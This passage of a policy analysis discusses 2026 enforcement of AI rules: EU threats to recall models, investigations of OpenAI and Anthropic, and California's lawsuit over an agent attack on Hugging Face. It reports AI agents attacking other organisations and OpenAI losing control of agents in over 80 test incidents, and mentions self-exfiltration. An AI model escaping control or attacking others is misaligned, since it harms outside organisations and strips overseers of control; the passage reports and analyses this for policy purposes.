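Developers would learn more from a decision on what "adequate" security means than from any of the current texts. On 11 September 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a large company, losing the European market for a model could cost far more than a fine.

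In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that attacked other organisations, not over stolen weights. The investigations could still lead to a ruling on how a provider must isolate and monitor its models, and the same controls help to prevent self-exfiltration. If the AI Office uses the code to judge the companies' conduct, the case for building to the code will get stronger. If it takes no action after such visible failures, or a court finds that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, companies will have less reason to exceed the minimum.

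California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit is the state's first big case against a frontier developer, and it rests on unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state still has to prove these allegations.

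The penalties are small for the industry. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 of them as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct.

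Court orders could matter more than any payment. If a judge required OpenAI to use particular controls in its test environments, OpenAI would have to meet a minimum security standard of a kind SB 53 does not set, and other developers would probably study it closely. A ruling that a company's public assurances about its safeguards are enforceable under ordinary consumer law would also give developers' own frameworks more legal weight. Such a ruling could apply to companies with too little revenue for SB 53's penalties, and to security promises made outside compliance documents.
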